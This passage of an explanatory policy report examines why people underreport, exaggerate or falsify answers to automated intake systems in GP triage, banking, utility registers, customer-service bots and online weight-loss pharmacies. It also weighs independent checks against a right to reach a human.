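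A more basic limit is that people can't tell an interviewer about a fact they never realised was important. If asked about her renewal, Ruth would probably have said it was quick and easy. The patients in Bristol had also already been diagnosed with anxiety or depression, so they knew more about their condition than someone who hadn't yet recognised it. Interviews with patients therefore reveal much more about reporting than about recognition.

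### Describing a problem without help

For *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, Turner, Morris and colleagues interviewed 19 patients and 18 practice staff in 2019 and early 2020. They found that writing to a practice gave patients more responsibility for explaining their own problem. One woman said that in a face-to-face appointment the doctor's responses show that somebody has understood, but she got no such signals from the form. Patients also had fewer chances to bring up something else. This matters for unusual cases because the second thing a patient mentions, such as dizziness brought up on the way out, may be the important one.

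Other patients found that writing helped them say more. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers studied Patchs, an online system whose chatbot asks fixed, open-ended questions before staff read the answers. They interviewed 25 patients and analysed 21,467 comments from 11,851 patients. Many liked using their own words and having time to edit them. One man said that in person he would probably just stick out his foot and ask the doctor to look, whereas online he thought about which points needed more detail. When the subject was sensitive, some patients felt less embarrassed writing about it, while others found the questions uncaring.

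A few patients worried that the system made them responsible for knowing what to include. One man pointed out that a doctor looking at a sore toe might notice something else wrong. Another patient had stopped giving details because the GP had twice not read them before the consultation. Customers of an AI service could also stop giving details if its human agents ignore the transcript and ask them to start again.

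These patients were all using the system, and only 11% of those invited to an interview took part, so the study provides little evidence about people who found the form too hard to complete. A practitioner in a very deprived area told Archer and colleagues that some patients there were "probably just missing out" because they couldn't fill in the form properly.

*How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis*, an interview study of people with long-term conditions, describes patients first deciding whether a symptom was a good enough reason to bother the GP. Someone who decides that it isn't may never report the symptom, even if the service makes its form much easier to use.

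Questions about obvious emergencies don't solve this. Some patients in Khan and colleagues' survey called such questions "stupid" or "irrelevant", and one complained of being asked whether she was breathing. A patient who has dismissed several pointless questions might answer the next one without reading it, although the survey didn't test this.

Staff can sometimes make up for a poor description. One GP told Turner and colleagues about an email whose medical history was hard to understand, so the GP offered the patient an appointment the next day. This is a good example of deferral because the GP treated confusion as a reason to find out more. The models in CARE-Bench, by contrast, often gave advice first.

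One practice in the same study used an automated triage algorithm that staff considered overcautious. It flagged minor problems as needing an appointment. It also raised safeguarding alerts when people wrote during the night that their mood was a bit low, even though they hadn't asked to be seen. The practice manager thought they were "just a bit blue". That may be right, but a seriously ill patient might also send a short message about low mood. The account comes from two staff members at one practice, so it shows that false alarms created work but not how many alarms were false.

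### Bending the answers

A woman in her thirties told Archer and colleagues that she had to "kind of bend it" to make the form work. Writing that she was "having a hard time" seemed to get her a doctor's appointment. Practitioners also said some patients exaggerated their symptoms to be seen sooner.

*Choreographing Triage*, a study of digital triage in NHS general practice, reports that patients learned to use phrases such as "severe mental illness" to signal urgency. One patient ignored the questions and filled every box with a demand, in capital letters, to see someone. In *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, a study of mental health assessments in the UK, a young man scored every symptom 10 because he feared that a lower score would disqualify him. Participants in that study understated their risk when asked about it.

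All of this is gaming, but it isn't necessarily dishonest.

Exaggerating symptoms is arguably dishonest, because a patient who scores a symptom 10 but believes it is a 6 has given a false answer. If that answer secures an appointment, somebody else may wait longer. In *People's experiences of using eConsult in Bristol*, a report on one of these forms by the local patient group Healthwatch Bristol, one person said that people call things urgent when they aren't in order to be seen. If enough people do this, the word "urgent" no longer distinguishes urgent cases from others, and patients who never learned which words work lose out most.

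On the other reading, the patient is making up for a form that doesn't fit the case. Some of the 26 people who spoke to Healthwatch Bristol had to choose options that were only "close enough" to their condition. Others picked an option that led the form to treat their problem as an emergency, which they knew it wasn't, so they started again and tried different answers. The young people who raised their scores said they wanted services to understand them properly. The woman who worked around the form may not have said anything false. She also told the interviewer that, when her motivation was low, having to wait until morning to phone the practice was a massive barrier.

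Repair fits most of these accounts better, because they describe people who needed help and doubted that the form would identify their need. But the accounts come from patients, and few people would volunteer that they had jumped the queue over something trivial. A fair test is whether a clinician who knew all the facts would have chosen the same route, but none of these studies applied it. If the clinician would have, the form needs fixing; otherwise, the patient has taken a place that someone else needed more.

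Adjusting answers to get around a form's mistake can do harm even when it is justified. The young man who rates everything ten out of ten may get an assessment, but the clinician can't tell from his ratings which symptom is worst. Restarting a form can be dangerous, because a patient who has a real emergency but doesn't believe the warning can change the answers as easily as one who has set off a false alarm. Their final forms could look identical. A service could keep the abandoned answers and show them to whoever reads the second attempt.

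### Customers who do not tell their bank

Banks also depend on people to say what is different about their circumstances. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned a survey of 1,500 adults in spring 2024. About 1,000 of them were in what it calls vulnerable circumstances, which include poor health, a recent bereavement or job loss, little financial resilience, and low confidence with money. According to the FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), only about 4 in 10 of this group had ever told a financial provider about their circumstances.

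The FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms to get the right support* (2025) puts the share who disclosed at 42%, mainly 19% who said the firm had encouraged them to speak up and 22% who had felt it was necessary. Firms had therefore encouraged nearly half of those who disclosed. This suggests that many people wait for the firm to ask, though it doesn't prove that encouragement works.

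While 58% had not explained their situation to a provider, only 25% said they felt uncomfortable doing so. Even if everyone who felt uncomfortable had stayed silent, they would account for fewer than half of the people who said nothing.

The survey asked those who felt uncomfortable why. Of these, 37% said they were embarrassed, 24% did not want to be treated differently, 23% feared a worse deal, and 19% hadn't known that the firm could help. The FCA later presented these as reasons for not disclosing, but some of the people who gave them may have told their provider anyway.

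The researchers also interviewed 20 customers in depth and found that they tended to disclose something only if it was obviously relevant to their finances. A woman whom the review calls Louise hadn't told any firm about her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". She may be right, since many people who count as vulnerable have routine requests that a bank can handle well without knowing about their health. The 42% figure therefore doesn't measure flag sensitivity. A man called Isaac, however, hid a gambling addiction because he assumed his bank would stop him from gambling. He understood why the fact mattered and withheld it to avoid the consequences, like the patient at the pharmacy counter.

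Older people in the survey were more likely to say they felt comfortable disclosing their needs. But in a commercial survey by Smart Money People, 80% of people aged 55 and over had never told a financial provider about their situation, the highest share of any age group. The Independent reports that this second survey covered 2,000 people, half of whom had recently been in circumstances suggesting vulnerability. Both findings could be true if older people don't mind telling their bank but see no reason to.

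Among people who disclosed, 74% said the provider asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. Others had to keep repeating themselves. Bridget, who is blind, said her providers often asked her to read out reference numbers. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) describes call handlers who didn't check what their firm had already recorded about a customer, and such a record is of little use if the next employee or AI agent doesn't see it.

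The same FCA review found that most firms struggled to identify vulnerable customers and encourage them to disclose their needs, particularly firms that deal with customers mainly online. In an earlier survey, 49% of firms with retail stockbroking clients had identified no vulnerable customers. With a share this high, some firms almost certainly missed people. Some may have few clients, and their clients may be wealthier than average, but wealthy people also fall ill and lose relatives.

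### Two registers with different results

Energy and water companies in the UK keep priority services registers, which list customers who need extra help, such as accessible bills or water deliveries when the supply fails. Many households have similar needs to report to both companies, so the registers allow a rare comparison, although they don't decide who gets to speak to a human.

The National Audit Office's *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026) found that 34% of households were on the energy register in 2024–25, but only 13% were on the water register. Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimates that another 40% of households might be eligible for the energy register. Ofwat, the water regulator, estimates that 52% of households in England and Wales may be eligible for the water register. By these estimates, the energy register includes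 about 46% of eligible households (34 of 74) and the water register 25% (13 of 52).

These estimates are rough, and they use different methods and cover different areas. But what the companies do explains the gap better than embarrassment does, because people probably aren't much more embarrassed to tell their water company about a disability than their energy supplier. Since January 2017, energy companies have had to identify eligible customers and promote the register, and the share of households on it has risen from 16% to 34%. Ofwat's minimum expectation that water companies should raise awareness dates only from December 2023.

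Many people don't know that the water register exists. Ofwat's 2024 announcement *Regulators and industry drive plans to step up support for vulnerable consumers* cites research suggesting that 17% of households were unaware of the register and would like to sign up, which is more than the share already on it. The regulators also encourage companies to share register records so that customers need to explain their circumstances only once.

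Higher registration isn't always better. Ofgem has noted that the broad eligibility rules could dilute the register's main purpose of protecting people at risk. If half of a water company's customers are on the priority list, the company still has to decide which of them to deliver water to first.

### Getting past the bot

Customers openly share advice on reaching a human. ConsumerAffairs' *Stuck with an AI bot?* recommends words such as "billing" and "legal", which companies often treat as high-risk. The writer avoids saying "technical support", even when that is the reason for the call, and instead says something like "cancel service" or "dispute charge". The article then advises readers to stop talking, because any further detail gives the bot more to respond to.

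This tactic combines a false flag with underreporting. The company doesn't learn what the problem is or how serious it is, and the person who answers may have to transfer the customer to technical support. The tactic would work on an AI agent that followed the sample instructions in Twilio's developer guide, which send billing disputes to a human. But the same advice would have helped Daniel, whose dispute was genuine.

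People used similar tricks on older systems. *Customer service on hold*, an article in The Conversation, describes a survey of 1,321 Americans and 50 follow-up interviews from about a decade ago. One woman said she did everything she could to avoid automated phone menus, including pretending not to speak English. Others opened a live chat while still on hold. In the survey, 69% agreed that the menus made it hard to describe their problem, which supports the idea that some customers were working around a badly designed system. A company in the industry funded the research, and modern AI agents understand ordinary speech far better than those menus did.

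The only figure found for how many people try to bypass an AI agent comes from Twilio, which sells customer-service software. Its *Why 78% of customers try to bypass your AI agent* reports that 78% of consumers have tried to get past one to reach a human. Twilio's examples of a bypass include pressing zero and repeatedly typing "agent", which is an honest request, so the figure doesn't measure how many people lie. The same research found that 63% of consumers wanted an easy way to reach a human at any point, but only 47% of brands offered one.

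## Cases and rules where a questionnaire alone was not enough

Someone who wants a medicine they shouldn't have may prefer that nobody looks closely at their case, unlike a customer who types "dispute". The best-documented examples come from weight-loss injections sold online in the UK. The injections are licensed for people with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, and for people who are overweight and have a related condition such as high blood pressure. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a false height or weight can make someone appear eligible.

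### Buyers who gave false answers

A young woman with anorexia bought weight-loss injections from a well-known online pharmacy for a year, although her weight was already unhealthily low. She gave false information in the pharmacy's questionnaires, and nobody checked her doctor's details (Independent Community Pharmacist, *GPhC 'very concerned' as patients with anorexia access GLP-1s online*). After ITV News reported her story in November 2025, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, apologised to patients with eating disorders who had obtained the drugs (Chemist+Druggist, *GPhC 'really sorry' after anorexia patients access weight loss jabs*).

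Photographs can be faked too. An ITV reporter used basic editing software to widen her face and body in photographs, and within a week three companies each sent a prescription. Three other women told her they had done the same, sometimes with a single image, according to STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs*.

In a 2026 test by the consumer group Which?, an undercover buyer gave a true weight, in the overweight range, but invented high blood pressure and a GP's address. Superdrug, MedExpress, Voy and Zava sent the injections. Four other pharmacies refused a consultation without real GP details, and two asked for proof of the condition.

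Doctors have seen serious harm from these medicines, but it is often unclear whether a false answer led to it. In the Society for Acute Medicine's *Urgent regulation needed for online weight loss drugs* (2024), the society's president-elect describes life-threatening complications, including inflammation of the pancreas, in people who had bought the drugs online without knowing the risk. Some may have answered every question honestly. An emergency doctor quoted in Which?'s *What to know about accessing weight-loss jabs privately* says that most of the patients she had treated for such problems were of normal weight, and that some had lied about their weight to online pharmacies while others had bought the drugs from beauticians.

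Some people at risk have no diagnosis to disclose. *Starvation ketosis following self-administered tirzepatide obtained via online services* (Yasui-Furukori, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-year-old woman in Japan who became ill after taking tirzepatide. Doctors diagnosed her anorexia only afterwards. If a form had asked whether she had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, she could truthfully have said no, and her medical records would have matched her answer.

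Journalists and doctors report cases because someone was harmed or a check failed, so these cases can't show how many buyers lie or how many of those who lie are harmed. ITV's survey of eating disorder clinics doesn't show this either. It found that 78% of 14 clinics had treated patients who got the drugs online, but that figure counts a clinic with one such patient the same as a clinic with fifty.

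### A clinician who saw only the answers

*Kim Robinson* (Parsley, 2025), a coroner's report to the UK health department, describes a death by suicide in Suffolk in May 2024. Robinson had chronic pain and mental health problems, and a loved one looked after her prescribed medicines to limit her access. She obtained another medicine from an online pharmacy by entering false details that met the form's requirements. A witness called the process a "tick-box" exercise.

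A GP approved the prescription without access to the patient's records. The inquest heard that the prescription would not have been made if the records had been available, and the coroner found that the patient would not have died without it.

The GP later suggested five changes to the online system:

- prescribers could see at least a summary of the patient's records;
- the service would refuse an order unless the patient agreed to share it with their usual doctor;
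- prescribers could add comments when they review a case;
- every consultation would include a question about suicidal thoughts or behaviour;
- prescriptions could be for smaller quantities.

The question would help with patients who are willing to answer it, but like the rest of the form, it relies on honesty. Smaller quantities and access to records protect people whatever they type. In 2019, after an earlier death, the same court had already warned about how easily people could obtain prescriptions online.

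None of the reports described here attributes a decision to an AI.

| Application | What was false | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson's, 2024 | Details on the form | A GP without access to her records |
| The woman with anorexia | Questionnaire answers | Not reported |
| ITV News test, three supplies | Photographs | Not reported |
| Which? test, four supplies | High blood pressure and a GP's address | Clinicians, according to Superdrug, Voy and Zava; MedExpress did not comment |

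Handing off to a human would have added little in several of these cases, because a clinician already made the final decision. The clinicians had no source of information other than the applicant. If an AI had passed the same form to the same GP, Robinson would have been no safer.

### What British pharmacies must now check

Under the GPhC's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025), prescribers should not rely on a questionnaire alone for several groups of medicines, including opioids, medicines that are especially dangerous in overdose, many medicines for long-term conditions, and all weight-management medicines. A pharmacy that does not meet the regulator's standards can face enforcement action.

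For weight management, the prescriber must verify the person's weight, height or BMI from a source other than the person's own statement. The GPhC accepts a video consultation, a meeting in person, clinical records, or confirmation from another healthcare provider such as the GP. A phone call isn't enough. A video consultation is not compulsory, although some news reports say it is.

A photograph or pre-recorded video is not enough by itself either, at least for a first supply. The GPhC explains in its *Providing weight management services FAQs* that people can edit images, and that weight is particularly hard to judge from them when BMI is between 25 and 30. For example, someone 165 cm tall reaches a BMI of 30 at about 82 kg. To claim a BMI of 30, an applicant of that height who weighs 62 kg has to overstate their weight by 20 kg, which should be obvious on a live video. One who weighs 76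 kg has to add only 6 kg, which a prescriber could easily miss unless the applicant stood on a scale.

The GPhC also expects pharmacist prescribers to verify the medical history of anyone who qualifies at a lower BMI because of another condition. This check should catch answers like the false claim of high blood pressure in the Which? test.

Consent is the weakest point. The prescriber may still supply the medicine to a patient who has no GP or won't allow contact with one, after weighing the risks and recording the reasons. This keeps treatment open to people without a regular doctor, but someone hiding an eating disorder can also refuse contact with their GP, though the weight check still applies to them. A prescriber who can't verify what they need to should direct the patient to another service that can assess them properly.

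The British rules are stricter than Utah's, which encourage a records check for most renewals without requiring one. For long-term conditions, a British prescriber has to confirm the patient's history with a GP, another provider or the records, and make sure that any necessary monitoring is in place. Even so, checking Ruth's history would have confirmed that she had high blood pressure and took lisinopril. Monitoring could have helped her much more, because a single blood pressure reading might have shown that her dose was too high. The GPhC allows patients to report some measurements themselves, including blood pressure.

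### How well the checks work

The best sign that the rules had an effect is that pharmacies are now harder to deceive about weight. In 2024, Which? found that it could proceed with several pharmacies' consultations by giving a false weight. By its 2026 test, weight checks had become much tighter, which the group links to the new guidance. But when a rule concentrates on one answer, people can lie about another instead. In the 2026 test, an invented blood pressure got past four of the ten pharmacies Which? names.

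Which? found that pharmacies now ask for photographs in tight clothing or with a bare midriff to check weight. These photographs are intrusive, and the regulator doesn't accept them alone for a first supply. They can be faked, as ITV showed with edited pictures. A live video or a photograph taken beside a scale would have been harder to fake, and some of the other companies ITV tried asked for one.

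Asking for documents is only a partly better check. One of the two pharmacies that asked Which? for proof of high blood pressure would accept a GP's letter, a labelled medicine packet or a screenshot of a prescription. This requirement would have stopped a buyer with nothing to show, but a determined one could edit a screenshot as easily as a photograph, a problem the pharmacy could avoid by asking the GP directly.

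The GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026) reviews inspections and complaints from 2024 and 2025, including 77 inspection reports that mentioned weight management. Inspectors assessed 26 standards in each inspection and found shortcomings in 106 of the 2,002 assessments (5.3%).

That percentage makes compliance look better than it was. Of the 106 shortcomings, 49 concerned the standard on identifying and managing risks. Each report covers that standard once, so about 64% of inspections found a problem with it. Common failings included missing or outdated risk assessments and no process for independently verifying BMI, but the review doesn't give a separate count for the BMI failing. The 64% figure can't be applied to all sellers, because inspectors may be more likely to mention a weight-loss service when something is wrong with it.

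The regulator also received 1,307 complaints and other concerns about these medicines, of which 1,099 came in 2025. About 11% concerned inadequate or inappropriate BMI checks. These complaints became noticeably more common from February 2025, when the new guidance came out. The guidance set out what people should expect, which gave them grounds to complain, so the increase doesn't show that checks got worse. The review didn't examine how investigations of the complaints ended.

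By January 2026, the GPhC had taken enforcement action against around 18 pharmacies whose online checks fell short. It then inspected the three pharmacies that had supplied ITV's reporter. Two weren't meeting all of its standards and the third remained under investigation, according to Pharmacy Business' *Doctored photos used to get skinny jabs online*. The regulator has also added independent checks of weight, height or BMI to its inspection framework, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC inspection framework update adds guidance on supervision, websites and weight loss*.

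It is unknown whether fewer people are coming to harm. Hospital admissions linked to these drugs could fall because of better checks or rise because more people take them. Stricter checks at pharmacies might also lead some buyers to turn to beauticians and other illegal sellers, who check nothing. A useful study would compare how often patients of strict and lax pharmacies need emergency care, allowing for differences in the patients' weight and health.

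### Companies that make false answers easy

A buyer who invents a medical condition is responsible for the lie, and Zava blamed the buyer in its reply to Which? The company said it relies on patients' "integrity and honesty" and that false information breaches its terms. In Independent Community Pharmacist's *Investigation finds online pharmacies sold weight loss jabs based on false information*, the company adds that making a false statement to obtain a prescription is a criminal offence. Such warnings probably deter some people, but they are much less likely to stop people with eating disorders, whom the checks most need to protect.

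Superdrug replied that its doctors had used their clinical judgement on the information the patient provided. That may be true, but doctors can't use their judgement to correct false information they have no reason to doubt.

Voy argued that the guidance doesn't require prescribers to verify every item. This is a reasonable reading of the passage on weight management, which singles out weight, height and BMI. It is a weak defence when a patient's eligibility depends on a medical condition, given what the regulator expects in such cases. But Voy also said that it prescribes to anyone with a BMI of 25 or more, even without a related condition, so the buyer's lie may have made no difference there. Doctors can lawfully prescribe outside a medicine's licence, and if a company routinely does so without requiring a related condition, patients have no reason to lie about having one.

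The GPhC's review describes a complaint about a questionnaire that listed the medicines that would disqualify an applicant, so people could see what to leave out. It also reports evidence that pharmacies had used online weight-loss forums to point out ways around eligibility checks or to promote sellers without proper checks. Other pharmacies reportedly paid social media influencers to advertise weight-loss drugs with discount codes.

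A seller earns money when it approves an order and loses the sale when a patient fails a check, so weak checks can be profitable even if nobody planned them that way. A questionnaire that reveals which medicines matter costs almost nothing to fix. The form can ask patients to list all their medicines, and software can then compare the list with the rules. Honest patients would have to type more and might forget a medicine that a checklist would have reminded them of, which is a reason to fill in the list from pharmacy records where possible.

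### The right to reach a human

The simplest way to keep customers from lying to get past a bot is to connect them to a person when they ask. The California bill would require large businesses to try to do so within 15 minutes, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic already gives patients a similar right to a physician's review.

Such a right works by making the lie pointless:

*advantage of lying = chance that a false claim reaches a human − chance that an honest request does*

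Suppose a company's bot transfers 95% of customers who say "dispute" but only 20% of those who ask for a person. A customer with a late parcel can raise their chance of a transfer from 20% to 95% by inventing a dispute. If the company honours every request for a person, that advantage disappears, and the customer can describe the real problem, so the agent learns about the parcel straight away. But if people with disputes still get a faster queue, customers still have a reason to invent one.

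The right also helps people who know something is wrong but don't want to type it. A patient who is embarrassed about drinking can ask for a physician without giving a reason. If the assistant had offered Daniel a person after his first message, he could have had his refund sooner, without having to persuade the assistant that the account was wrong.

Ruth would have had the same right but no reason to use it. In the earlier example of 10,000 contacts, 100 of the 400 users with unusual cases didn't realise their cases were unusual. Suppose a new right led the other 300 to ask for a human, along with 20% of the 9,600 routine users. Staff would take 2,220 cases instead of 720. At 10 minutes each, their work would rise from 120 hours to 370, and the 100 unusual cases would still go unnoticed.

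A right to contact a human helps only if someone answers. The GPhC already expects online pharmacies to tell patients how to contact a pharmacist or prescriber with a problem, yet its review describes unanswered emails, disconnected phone lines, and automatic replies promising a call from a clinician that never came. Some of these patients were reporting side effects, so they had already recognised that something was wrong. A law that sets a time limit should therefore also require companies to record how long people wait and how many give up.

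### Choosing between checks and a right to a human

Checks and a right to a human deal with opposite motives, so one can't replace the other.

| | Independent checks | A right to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Failure addressed | False or missing answers that a record or measurement can expose | False flags from people who only want a human, and silence from people who don't want to give a reason |
| What remains | Facts that nobody checks or records, such as a new symptom | People who see no reason to ask, or who want to avoid a human |
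| Main cost | Time for prescribers, GPs and honest patients | Staff time for routine cases, and longer queues |
| People it can exclude | Those without a GP, suitable records or a usable way to prove their weight | Those who can't stay in the queue |

The burden of checking falls largely on people who told the truth. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a weight-loss medicine and 50 have overstated their weight. A five-minute video call with each applicant takes about 83 hours. If the service catches 45 of the 50, it spends a little under two hours on calls for each false application it finds. If 20 honest applicants can't complete the check, the service also turns away nearly one honest applicant for every two people it catches.

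The GPhC's review mentions some of these honest applicants, wheelchair users who sent weights measured on a hoist scale, which pharmacies rejected as insufficient. A good rule would let the prescriber accept any reliable measurement, and the guidance seems flexible enough for that. GP practices also complained that online prescribers were asking them to confirm that the medicines were clinically appropriate, which the prescriber should decide. Asking GPs only for a recent weight and relevant diagnoses would take less of their time and leave the responsibility with the seller.

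In customer service, a right to reach a human is usually the better first step. A false dispute wastes a few minutes of an agent's time, while requiring proof before a transfer would block people like Daniel, whose records are wrong. Checking users' answers matters more in online prescribing, because patients who are hiding the most are also the least likely to ask for a doctor. Prescribers can reserve the strictest checks for medicines where a false answer could do serious harm.

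For a renewal like Ruth's, the useful check is a recent blood-pressure reading, taken at home or at a pharmacy. It would take her a few minutes, and she wouldn't need to know that her dizziness mattered.
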